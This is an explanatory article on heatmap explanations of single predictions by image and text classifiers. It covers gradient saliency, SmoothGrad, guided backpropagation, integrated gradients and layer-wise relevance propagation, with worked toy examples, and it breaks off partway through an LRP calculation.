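# Heatmap explanations of single predictions from pixels and word sequences

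## What a heatmap says about a single prediction

A heatmap explanation shows the input to a trained machine-learning model, a photograph or a piece of text, with each pixel or word coloured by its relevance to one prediction. In a typical case from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017), an image classifier labels a photograph "rooster", and the heatmap for that label is brightest on the bird's red comb and wattle. Researchers also call these heatmaps saliency maps, pixel attributions or feature attributions. The methods that produce them compute quite different quantities, so two maps of the same prediction can look alike but mean different things.

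### From pixels and words to numbers

An image enters a model as a grid of integers. In *Lecture 2* of a Stanford course on computer vision, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) use the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture. Each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, which makes 1.44 million numbers in total.

Text takes an extra step, in which software cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used 300 numbers per word and cut every document off after 400 words, so a long document became 120,000 numbers. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), a companion paper by the same group, describes how a small network produces such embeddings. The network learns to predict the middle word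 of a passage from the words around it, and the numbers it learns for each word become that word's embedding.

A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer (a "neuron") multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, very often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Most models in the heatmap literature follow one of three designs.

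A convolutional network slides filters, which are small blocks of weights, across the input and records how strongly each position matches. The resulting grids of numbers are its feature maps. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the maps usually shrink from layer to layer, so a single number in a late layer summarises a large region of the input. The design also works for text. Arras and colleagues ran 800 filters over pairs of neighbouring words, kept each filter's strongest response anywhere in the document, and used those 800 numbers to compute scores for twenty newsgroup topics.

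A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time, and at each step it updates a list of numbers that summarizes the tokens so far. The first word can affect the output only if its effect on this list lasts through all the later updates.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the tokens of a passage together. In each layer, it updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions (attention weights) that it computes for each passage. This mixing does not by itself depend on word order, so designers supply each token's position separately.

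### The target score and its gradient

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit. A formula called softmax converts the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

A language model does the same, with one logit for every token that could come next. A heatmap explains only one of these numbers, the target score. This is usually the logit, as in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain why in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*: the probability of a class can go up just because the scores of other classes go down. Suppose a network gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1, so the probability of "cat" is 73%. If someone paints over a dog-like patch and the "dog" logit drops to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 88%, although the "cat" logit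 has not changed. A map of the probability would therefore mix evidence about dogs into an explanation of "cat".

Many heatmap methods need the gradient of the target score. For one input number $x_i$, the derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and all other inputs stay fixed. If the derivative is 0.3, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the inputs, and backpropagation computes the whole list in a single pass, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient to approximate the network near the given image. There, the score is approximately $w^{T}x + b$, a weighted sum whose weights $w$ are the gradient,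 but further away the approximation can be badly wrong.

### Why raw inputs are a problem

It is easy to explain the predictions of a medical model that multiplies a few inputs, such as age, heart rate and weight, by fixed coefficients and adds the results. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that for a linear model $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_D x_D$, there is a standard way to calculate how much each feature contributed relative to some reference input $\tilde{x}$. Feature $i$ accounts for $\beta_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$ of the difference between the predictions for $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. If every year of age adds 0.02 to a risk score and the patient is thirty years older than the reference patient, age contributed 0.6, a number that a doctor can understand and disagree with.

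A deep network's predictions are hard to explain because, as Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps*, its computations are long and hard to follow, and its inputs are very small things with little meaning of their own. Even an accurate report that the green value of the pixel in row 412, column 87 contributed 0.0003 would be useless. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, would be suspicious if a single pixel's colour correlated with the output "dog", because the correlation would probably be a statistical accident or a flaw in the training data. A component of a word embedding is even harder to interpret, because nobody can look at it.

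Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, class arrays of pixels and sequences of words as domains a human can make sense of, and abstract embedding spaces as domains a human cannot. A heatmap shows each score at the position of its input, so people can read the scores as part of the picture or sentence. The map contains only scores at positions, and the viewer groups the bright pixels into a comb or a wattle. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that knowing where in an image a network gets its information does not tell us what the network does with it.

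### Reading the colours

To make a heatmap, one fixes a model, an input and a class $c$, and a method then computes a score $R_i$ for each input number. Since nobody wants three maps per photograph or 300 per sentence, one combines the scores that belong together. The score of a pixel is usually the sum over its colour channels, and the score of the word at position $t$ is the sum over the $D$ components of its embedding:

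$$R(w_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} R_{i,t}$$

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat a positive score as evidence that the thing to be detected is present and a negative score as evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses a common colour scale based on these signs. It rescales the scores to between −1 and 1 and shows pixels that favour the class in red and pixels that contradict it in blue. If one rescales each map separately, though, one can compare colours only within a map, because the deepest red in one image may stand for a much larger score than the deepest red in the next.

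Some maps have no signs, so they show that a pixel matters but not in which direction. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, took the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels instead of the sum. If the red channel scores 0.4, the blue channel −0.4 and the green channel 0, the sum is zero and the pixel stays blank, while the maximum is 0.4 and the pixel is highlighted.

Whoever draws the heatmap also chooses the class it explains, which need not be the one the model picked. Samek and colleagues show a newsgroup post that a network correctly assigned to the topic of medicine. In the signed map for "medicine", words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" are red, while "astronaut" and "Shuttle" are blue because they point to the topic of space and so count against medicine. Arras and colleagues drew maps of a single post for several topics, and in their signed maps the word "ride"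 counted heavily against the topics other than motorcycles.

Comparing the maps for different classes can also reveal that a map is uninformative. Rudin prints two maps of one dog photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such a map cannot explain why the network preferred the husky. Rudin objects that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, so readers can't make this comparison.

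### One prediction, right or wrong

The rooster map concerns one photograph, and the same network might recognise the next rooster by its tail. Describing what a network has learned about roosters in general is a different task, and Simonyan and colleagues tackled both in one paper. For the general task, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise a class's score, which produced odd synthetic pictures containing several aspects of the class. To explain a single prediction, they mapped the gradient for a real, unaltered photograph.

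A heatmap also doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of an octopus as an eel, with a probability of 70%. Every method tried still produces a map for "eel", and one map looks sensible because it mostly highlights the animal. A map of an error can still be useful. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, a study of brain scans, presents one average map for Alzheimer's patients the network identified correctly and another for healthy people it mistook for patients.

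Accuracy is therefore separate from faithfulness, which is whether the map shows what the model used. Plausibility, which is whether the map looks right to a person, establishes neither. The map explains the model, not the rooster. However, some researchers train a model on a person's judgements and explain the model in place of the person, which makes the result a model-based explanation.

### Three questions behind one score

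A high score for a pixel might mean that a small change to the pixel would change the prediction (sensitivity), that the pixel supplied a large share of the target score (contribution), or that removing the pixel would lower the target score (removal effect). People easily confuse the three because they are all shown as coloured pictures.

Montavon and colleagues use a car detector to distinguish sensitivity ("what makes this image more/less a car?") from contribution ("what makes this image a car?"). In the rooster photograph, yellow flowers cover part of the bird. Samek and colleagues observe that a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, since changing those pixels could reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. A contribution map should leave them out, because yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. To illustrate removal, Bau describes an experiment in which Zeiler and Fergus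 moved a small grey square across an image and recorded how far the score fell at each position. For a dog that the network had labelled "Pomeranian", the score depended very strongly on the face.

In a linear model, the distinction between sensitivity, contribution and the effect of removing an input hardly matters. If the score is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the sensitivity to $x_1$ is $w_1$, its contribution measured from zero is $w_1 x_1$, and setting it to zero lowers the score by the same $w_1 x_1$. Anyone who knows the weights and the input can work out all three. In a non-linear model these simple relations can fail, as two very small models show.

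### Two word detectors

Let $x_1$ be 1 if a certain word occurs in a text and 0 if it does not, and let $x_2$ do the same for a second word. The "either" detector computes $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$. A complaint filter could use it to respond to "awful" or "dreadful", with no stronger response when both occur. The "both" detector computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and could detect whether "not" and "good" occur in the same short review.

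| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | "either" | "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These functions resemble test cases in the literature. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, draw the "either" detector as a small network in which a hidden unit computes $h = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and the output is $1 - h$. They also examine $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1 x_2$. The minimum and the product match the "both" detector when the inputs are 0 or 1, but not in between. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, the minimum is 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the "both" detector gives 0. No real text contains half a word, so the three functions agree on every real text, but a method that relies on gradients or on intermediate inputs can still return different scores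 for them.

When both words are present, each detector outputs 1. Sarpong and Commey use the product of these outputs to argue that two methods can assign responsibility to the words differently without either being wrong, because each compares the input with something different.

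## Sensitivity: which small changes would alter the prediction

A sensitivity map compares an input with other inputs a tiny step away. The simplest way to make one is to display the gradient of the target score.

### From the gradient to a picture

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, but the map has room for one number. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the usual solution as a norm over the red, green and blue channels of pixel $p$:

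$$R_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{p,r}},\ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{p,g}},\ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{p,b}} \right) \right\|_q$$

With $q = \infty$ the score is the largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues used, and with $q = 2$ it is the square root of the sum of squares. Derivatives of 0.3, −0.4 and 0 give a score of 0.4 with $q = \infty$ and 0.5 with $q = 2$. Both choices discard the sign, which may matter little for photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a white ball on a dark background would have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although both are balls.

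The idea is older than deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability, and they kept the signs. They tested this on a classifier that told handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier produced only labels, which have no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth approximation that disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits. The maps for the twos marked blank areas where an eight would have ink. When they edited each digit in equal steps along the gradient, some of the twos turned into eights as the missing strokes filled in, but some of the eights never became twos.

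Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a deep network with 1,000 classes and checked whether the bright pixels lie on the object. A segmentation program took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, then used them to outline the object. In a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, counting the best of five guesses per image. The winner, which was trained on marked object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The result is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, so the gradient clearly carries some information about location. But the segmentation program also contributed to this accuracy. Simonyan and colleagues added it because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

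### What would make it more of a rooster

A pixel can have a large derivative without supporting the label, as Samek and colleagues illustrate with the yellow flowers in front of the rooster. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar map for "scooter" that is bright on an empty stretch of street, where drawing something like a motorbike would raise the score.

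They also make the point with a linear classifier, whose sensitivity map depends only on the weights. If a pixel's value indicates whether a feature is present at that position, a weight of 5 gives the position a score of 5 even when the feature is absent and contributes nothing.

The flowers and the street are less clear-cut than the linear case. Replacing flowers with feathers is a large change, and a gradient measures only the effect of tiny ones. The flowers will be bright only if a slight shift towards rooster colours would raise the score. The same group's sensitivity map for "volcano" is bright on plain sky, and it is hard to tell whether this reflects a mountain that could be there or just noise.

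It is sometimes reasonable for a heatmap to mark what is missing. Baehrens and colleagues argue that the classifier called a digit a two rather than an eight because certain strokes were absent. That seems a good explanation for a choice between two similar classes.

### Gradients on words

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the method to text. They computed the absolute derivative of the score with respect to each component of each word's embedding and drew the results as a grid with one row per word. In a second experiment, with a model that reads a sentence and reproduces it, they averaged over the 1,000 components to get one number per word.

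Sensitivity is harder to interpret for text because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot change by a small amount. Slightly changing the embedding of "hate" gives a list of numbers that most likely matches no word, so the derivative describes how the prediction responds to inputs that nobody could type.

Li and colleagues trained three recurrent networks to classify sentiment. For "I hate the movie", the sensitivity maps for all three were brightest on "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's map highlighted only the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. The same network classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive with high confidence, so its prediction for the full sentence must have relied on "I hate the movie", which the map left dark. Li and colleagues suggest that first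 derivatives may be too rough an approximation for such a non-linear model.

### Saturation

A gradient can be zero for an input that the model used, as the two word detectors show. When both words are present, slightly decreasing $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers the output of "both", $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, by the same amount, so its gradient is $(1, 1)$. For "either", $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the sum is 2 and the output is capped at 1, so slightly changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ has no effect and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. The complaint filter's heatmap for a text containing "awful" and "dreadful" is therefore zero for every word, although the filter flagged the text because of those two words.

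| $x_1, x_2$ | "either": output | "either": gradient | "both": output | "both": gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |

With one word present, both functions are at a corner, where the derivative does not exist, so the middle row depends on a convention. The table follows Simonyan and colleagues' paper, in which a unit's derivative is zero unless its input is above zero. Under that rule, the "either" detector has a non-zero gradient only when neither word is present.

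Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the score has reached a level where small changes no longer move it. Sarpong and Commey describe the same effect in networks whose units output zero for negative inputs, since these units pass back no gradient while they are off. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also describes it in the memory units of recurrent networks, where the gates' outputs level off at both ends of their range. Saturation would also produce the dark first clause in Li and colleagues' example, though they did not test for it.

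Probabilities also saturate, which is another reason to explain the logit instead of the probability. The derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ this is about 0.01, so the values in the map of a very confident prediction are close to zero.

Baehrens and colleagues already knew of this problem. At the centre of a cluster of examples, the class probability peaks, so its gradient is zero. They proposed using second derivatives there, which show the line along which the probability falls fastest, but not which way to move along it. They conceded that this also fails where the function is completely flat, as the "either" function is when both words are present. Later methods such as integrated gradients collect derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, not just at the input.

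### Noise, and averaging it away

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots, only roughly concentrated on the object. Smilkov and colleagues think this is probably because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, though they admit that the network might really depend on scattered pixels. To check, they gradually changed an image's pixel values in a random direction, by so little that the first and last versions look identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly along the way.

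Each unit that replaces negative values with zero passes the gradient through when the unit's input is positive and blocks it otherwise. As the network's input changes, units switch on or off and the gradient jumps. Shrikumar and colleagues object that importance scores can therefore change suddenly when the input has barely changed.

The gradient jumps more in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied small networks with one input and one output so that they could plot the gradient as a curve. The curve looked like a random walk with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighbouring points. They proved that in a plain network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with each layer, so ten layers bring it below 0.001. Skip connections, which carry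 a layer's input forward unchanged alongside its output, greatly slow this decay. The proof covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the $n$ gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

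Here $M_c$ is the ordinary gradient map for class $c$. The paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. In a random sample of 200 images, the averaged maps looked consistently more coherent than the ordinary ones.

That verdict concerns plausibility, and Smilkov and colleagues only conjecture why the method works. According to Sarpong and Commey, the average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, in which every score is an average over noisy copies of the input. With 20% noise, those copies differ from the original far more than the invisibly altered inputs in the fluctuation experiment did. A SmoothGrad map may look cleaner because it explains a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

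Averaging also doesn't reliably fix saturation. For the "either" detector with both words present and noise of 0.2 on each input, the sum drops below 1 in about one copy in 5,000, so averaging 50 copies will almost always return exactly zero.

### Changing the backward pass

Two other methods give much sharper pictures by altering backpropagation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used deconvolution to find which pattern in an image had excited a given feature map. Their method runs the network in reverse from that feature map down to the pixels, applying the same filters flipped. Where max-pooling had kept only the largest value in a small region, the method puts the signal back at that value's original position. At each rectifying unit, it sets negative backward signals to zero.

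Simonyan and colleagues showed that this last step is the only difference from computing a gradient. An ordinary gradient passes through a unit if the unit's forward input was positive. Deconvolution ignores the forward input and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the conditions in guided backpropagation, which requires both to be positive. Four units are enough to compare the rules:

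| Forward input | Backward signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues dropped the negative signals because these come from neurons that reduce the activity under study. They acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient. It still looks impressive, with crisp outlines of eyes, fur and whiskers.

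Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the crispness in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For each small patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded positively to the patch. A random filter that responds positively to a patch resembles it slightly. Because the method removes all negative signals, the filters enter the sum with only positive weights. Their random parts average out, leaving the patch. Together, the patches approximately reproduce the input image, whichever class is being explained.

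In the same network, an ordinary gradient gives noise because positive and negative weights cancel out any resemblance to the image. Deconvolution also gives noise unless the network has max-pooling, which mostly selects the filters that responded and so makes the image reappear.

The theorem holds for random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument and experiments. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the reconstruction is partial and leaves out the background. On 10,000 photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The maps differed far less for guided backpropagation and deconvolution than for the plain gradient. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation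 and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same.

This is strong evidence against using either method to explain why a network chose one class over another, and guided backpropagation also fails tests that compare trained networks with randomised ones. It is weaker evidence for the gradient, because an untrained network's gradient maps also differ between classes, and those differences explain nothing. Deconvolution still has some use for its original purpose. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the pattern it had picked out for a feature map, that feature map's activity dropped sharply.

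### The case for the plain gradient

An ordinary gradient needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs about fifty. It also needs no baseline or noise level, so two people explaining the same score of the same model will get the same numbers, apart from differences in convention at points where the gradient is undefined. Baehrens and colleagues remark that the gradient by definition follows the model exactly, including its mistakes.

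The raw gradient also accurately describes the effect of small changes. Nie and colleagues made their false busby with a standard technique that shifts each pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. Someone who wants to change a prediction with an invisible change is better served by the raw gradient, including its dots, because smoothing could remove the information they need.

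In some fields, people ask about changes anyway. A chemist modifying a promising drug candidate, for example, wants to know which modifications make it more likely to damage DNA. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to predict such damage from counts of 142 molecular substructures and computed gradients for 4,512 compounds. When they ranked the substructures by average derivative, nine of the ten known to cause damage came near the top, and the five known to prevent it had an average rank of 138. The individual gradients also showed an exception that the ranking could not. Epoxides, a group of substructures that usually raise the risk, had derivatives just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them, and toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to their effect.

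## Contribution: dividing the score among pixels or words

A contribution map treats the target score as a total and divides it among the inputs. If a classifier gives a review a logit of 6 for "positive", the scores of the words should add up to 6, or to the difference between 6 and the logit for some baseline text. This requirement is conservation, also known as completeness. With $f(x)$ for the target score and $\tilde{x}$ for the baseline, it reads

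$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$$

Conservation turns scores into shares that one can add up over an image region or a phrase, but it is a very weak requirement on its own. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two maps that satisfy it for any image. One map gives every pixel an equal share, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Every method in this family therefore needs a further principle for dividing the score.

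### Weight times input

For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the obvious contribution of input $i$ is $w_i x_i$. Suppose a review contains "great", with a weight of 3, and "slow", with a weight of −1, and the bias $b$ is zero. Then "great" contributes 3 and "slow" contributes −1, for a total score of 2.

Even here, conservation alone would allow a worse division of the score. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. It would give "great" 1.5 and "slow" 0.5, which also add up to 2, but "slow" would then count as evidence for a good review. They reject the rule because it gives every score the same sign as the prediction.

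The bias $b$ does not belong to any input. Bach and colleagues' linear example spreads it evenly over all inputs, while other rules leave it out, so the contributions sum to $f(x) - b$. Measuring contributions relative to a baseline $\tilde{x}$ avoids the problem, because $b$ cancels in $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$.

### Why a non-linear model leaves a choice

When "not" and "good" both occur, the "both" detector, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, outputs 1. We can divide that 1 between the two words as 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 0.9 and 0.1. All of these splits conserve the score, and nothing in the function makes one better than another, since neither word alone raises the output above 0. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues make the same point about the product $x \cdot y$, whose factors "only matter jointly".

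A Taylor decomposition replaces the model with a linear approximation and divides the approximation's score among the pixels or words. It takes a root point, an input $\tilde{x}$ for which the score is zero, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference $x - \tilde{x}$. For a picture of a building, the ideal root point would be the same picture with the building blurred out, so that the difference contains only the building. Such root points are hard to find. Bach and colleagues warn that a search near the original image can end at a root point that looks identical to it, which makes the resulting map uninformative.

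Gradient times input, a version that takes less computation, sets $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Montavon and colleagues show that these contributions add up exactly to the score in a network without biases whose units are rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. With biases, the total can be far from the score. When both words are present, each detector's score is 1, but the method gives the words 1 and 1 for the "both" detector, a total of 2, and 0 and 0 for the "either" detector, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

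The scores can also jump when the output barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit, $\text{relu}(x - 10)$. The input's contribution is 0 just below $x = 10$ and slightly more than 10 just above it, where the bias contributes −10.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid relying on the gradient at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the gradient along the way:

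$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the amount by which input $i$ changes along it. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes in the score along the line gives the total change.

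For the word detectors, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, both coordinates equal $\alpha$.

- The "either" detector computes $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Both derivatives are 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, where the output reaches its cap, and 0 afterwards. Their average is 0.5, so each word gets 0.5.
- The "both" detector computes $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$. Both derivatives are 0 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 afterwards. Each word again gets 0.5.

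This fixes saturation, since the complaint filter's map is no longer blank for a text with "awful" and "dreadful". But the "either" and "both" detectors get identical maps, although one word alone would have been enough for the first and useless to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With 10 points, the formula from Sundararajan and colleagues gives each word in the "either" detector 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the derivative at the halfway point is zero under the usual convention. With 100 points it gives 0.49. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of its correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up as completeness requires,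 the sum needs more points.

Dividing the score also lets us describe how much groups of inputs contribute. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguishes a bad explanation from a badly behaved model, so they based their argument mainly on two axioms.

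One axiom is called sensitivity, although it concerns contributions and not sensitivity maps. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model gives them different scores, that feature must get a non-zero contribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom when the score has saturated.

The other axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Integrated gradients satisfies it because derivatives depend only on the function a network computes. It also satisfies the first axiom, because completeness implies that axiom.

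Paths other than the straight line also satisfy these axioms. For example, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 first and $x_2$ afterwards preserves completeness, but it gives $x_1$ the entire score in the "either" detector and $x_2$ the entire score in the "both" detector. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it always treats symmetrical inputs alike, and they prove that no other single path does.

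They also argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a slightly longer list of axioms. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. That paper offers four replacements, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in some class that satisfies a particular set of axioms.

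Even a correct uniqueness proof settles the choice of method only for people who accept its axioms, and reasonable axioms can lead to different scores. For example, suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the input is $(1, 3)$ and the baseline is zero. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". They suspect that Shapley values could suffer from artificial mixtures of input and baseline unlike anything in the training data. The same concern applies to their own method, integrated gradients, which evaluates the network on photographs at 10% brightness and on word embeddings that match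 no word.

### What stands for nothing

Because of the factor $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$, a pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero, however strongly the network relies on it. For a picture of a black beetle on a white table, a black baseline could leave the beetle blank in the map, while a white baseline would leave the table blank instead. Both maps satisfy completeness and all the other axioms.

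Handwritten digits usually appear as white ink on black. If a classifier recognises a two partly by the absence of strokes that an eight would have, as Baehrens and colleagues argued, integrated gradients with a black baseline can never mark those areas, because their pixels are identical to the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero that also conveys "a complete absence of signal". The second condition is necessary because someone can invisibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and a map measured from that baseline would show traces of the microscope. An image of pure noise would satisfy both conditions, but they found that black may give cleaner pictures, which is an argument from plausibility.

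For text, they use an embedding of all zeros. No word has this embedding, so it isn't a valid input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a complete lack of importance.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by deciding what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they got sensible results using the average frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, and also from averaging the maps over many shuffled copies of the sequence, which keep its composition but not its order. Expected gradients, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes as a generalisation of integrated gradients, also uses a distribution of baselines. Averaging over baselines reduces the problem with black pixels, because few pixels match every baseline, but one still has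 to choose the distribution.

*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) raises a related complaint, that adding a constant to every input can change integrated gradients but not gradient maps. This happens, for example, when engineers recode pixels from 0–255 to a range centred on zero and adjust the network to match. A baseline of zero then means mid-grey instead of black. Shifting the baseline along with the data keeps the scores the same, so the complaint is a reason to state what the baseline depicts and not just that it is "zero".

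### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues' layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score at the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. It requires neither a baseline nor a path. Montavon and colleagues compare this division to an electrical circuit, where as much current leaves each junction as enters it.

Let $a_j$ be the output of unit $j$ in one layer and $w_{jk}$ its weight in unit $k$ of the next. During the prediction, unit $k$ received $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ from unit $j$, plus its own bias $b_k$. The basic rule divides the relevance $R_k$ in proportion to these amounts:

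$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} + b_k} \, R_k$$

A small network without biases is enough to see the procedure. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{relu}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{relu}(2x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + 4h_2$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $y = 6$. The backward pass has three steps.

1. The output starts with a relevance of 6. It received 2 from $h_1$ and 4 from $h_2$, so $h_1$ gets 2 and $h_2$ gets 4.
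2. The unit $h_1$ received 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, a sum of 2. Its relevance is also 2, so $x_1$ gets 3 and $x_2$ gets −1.
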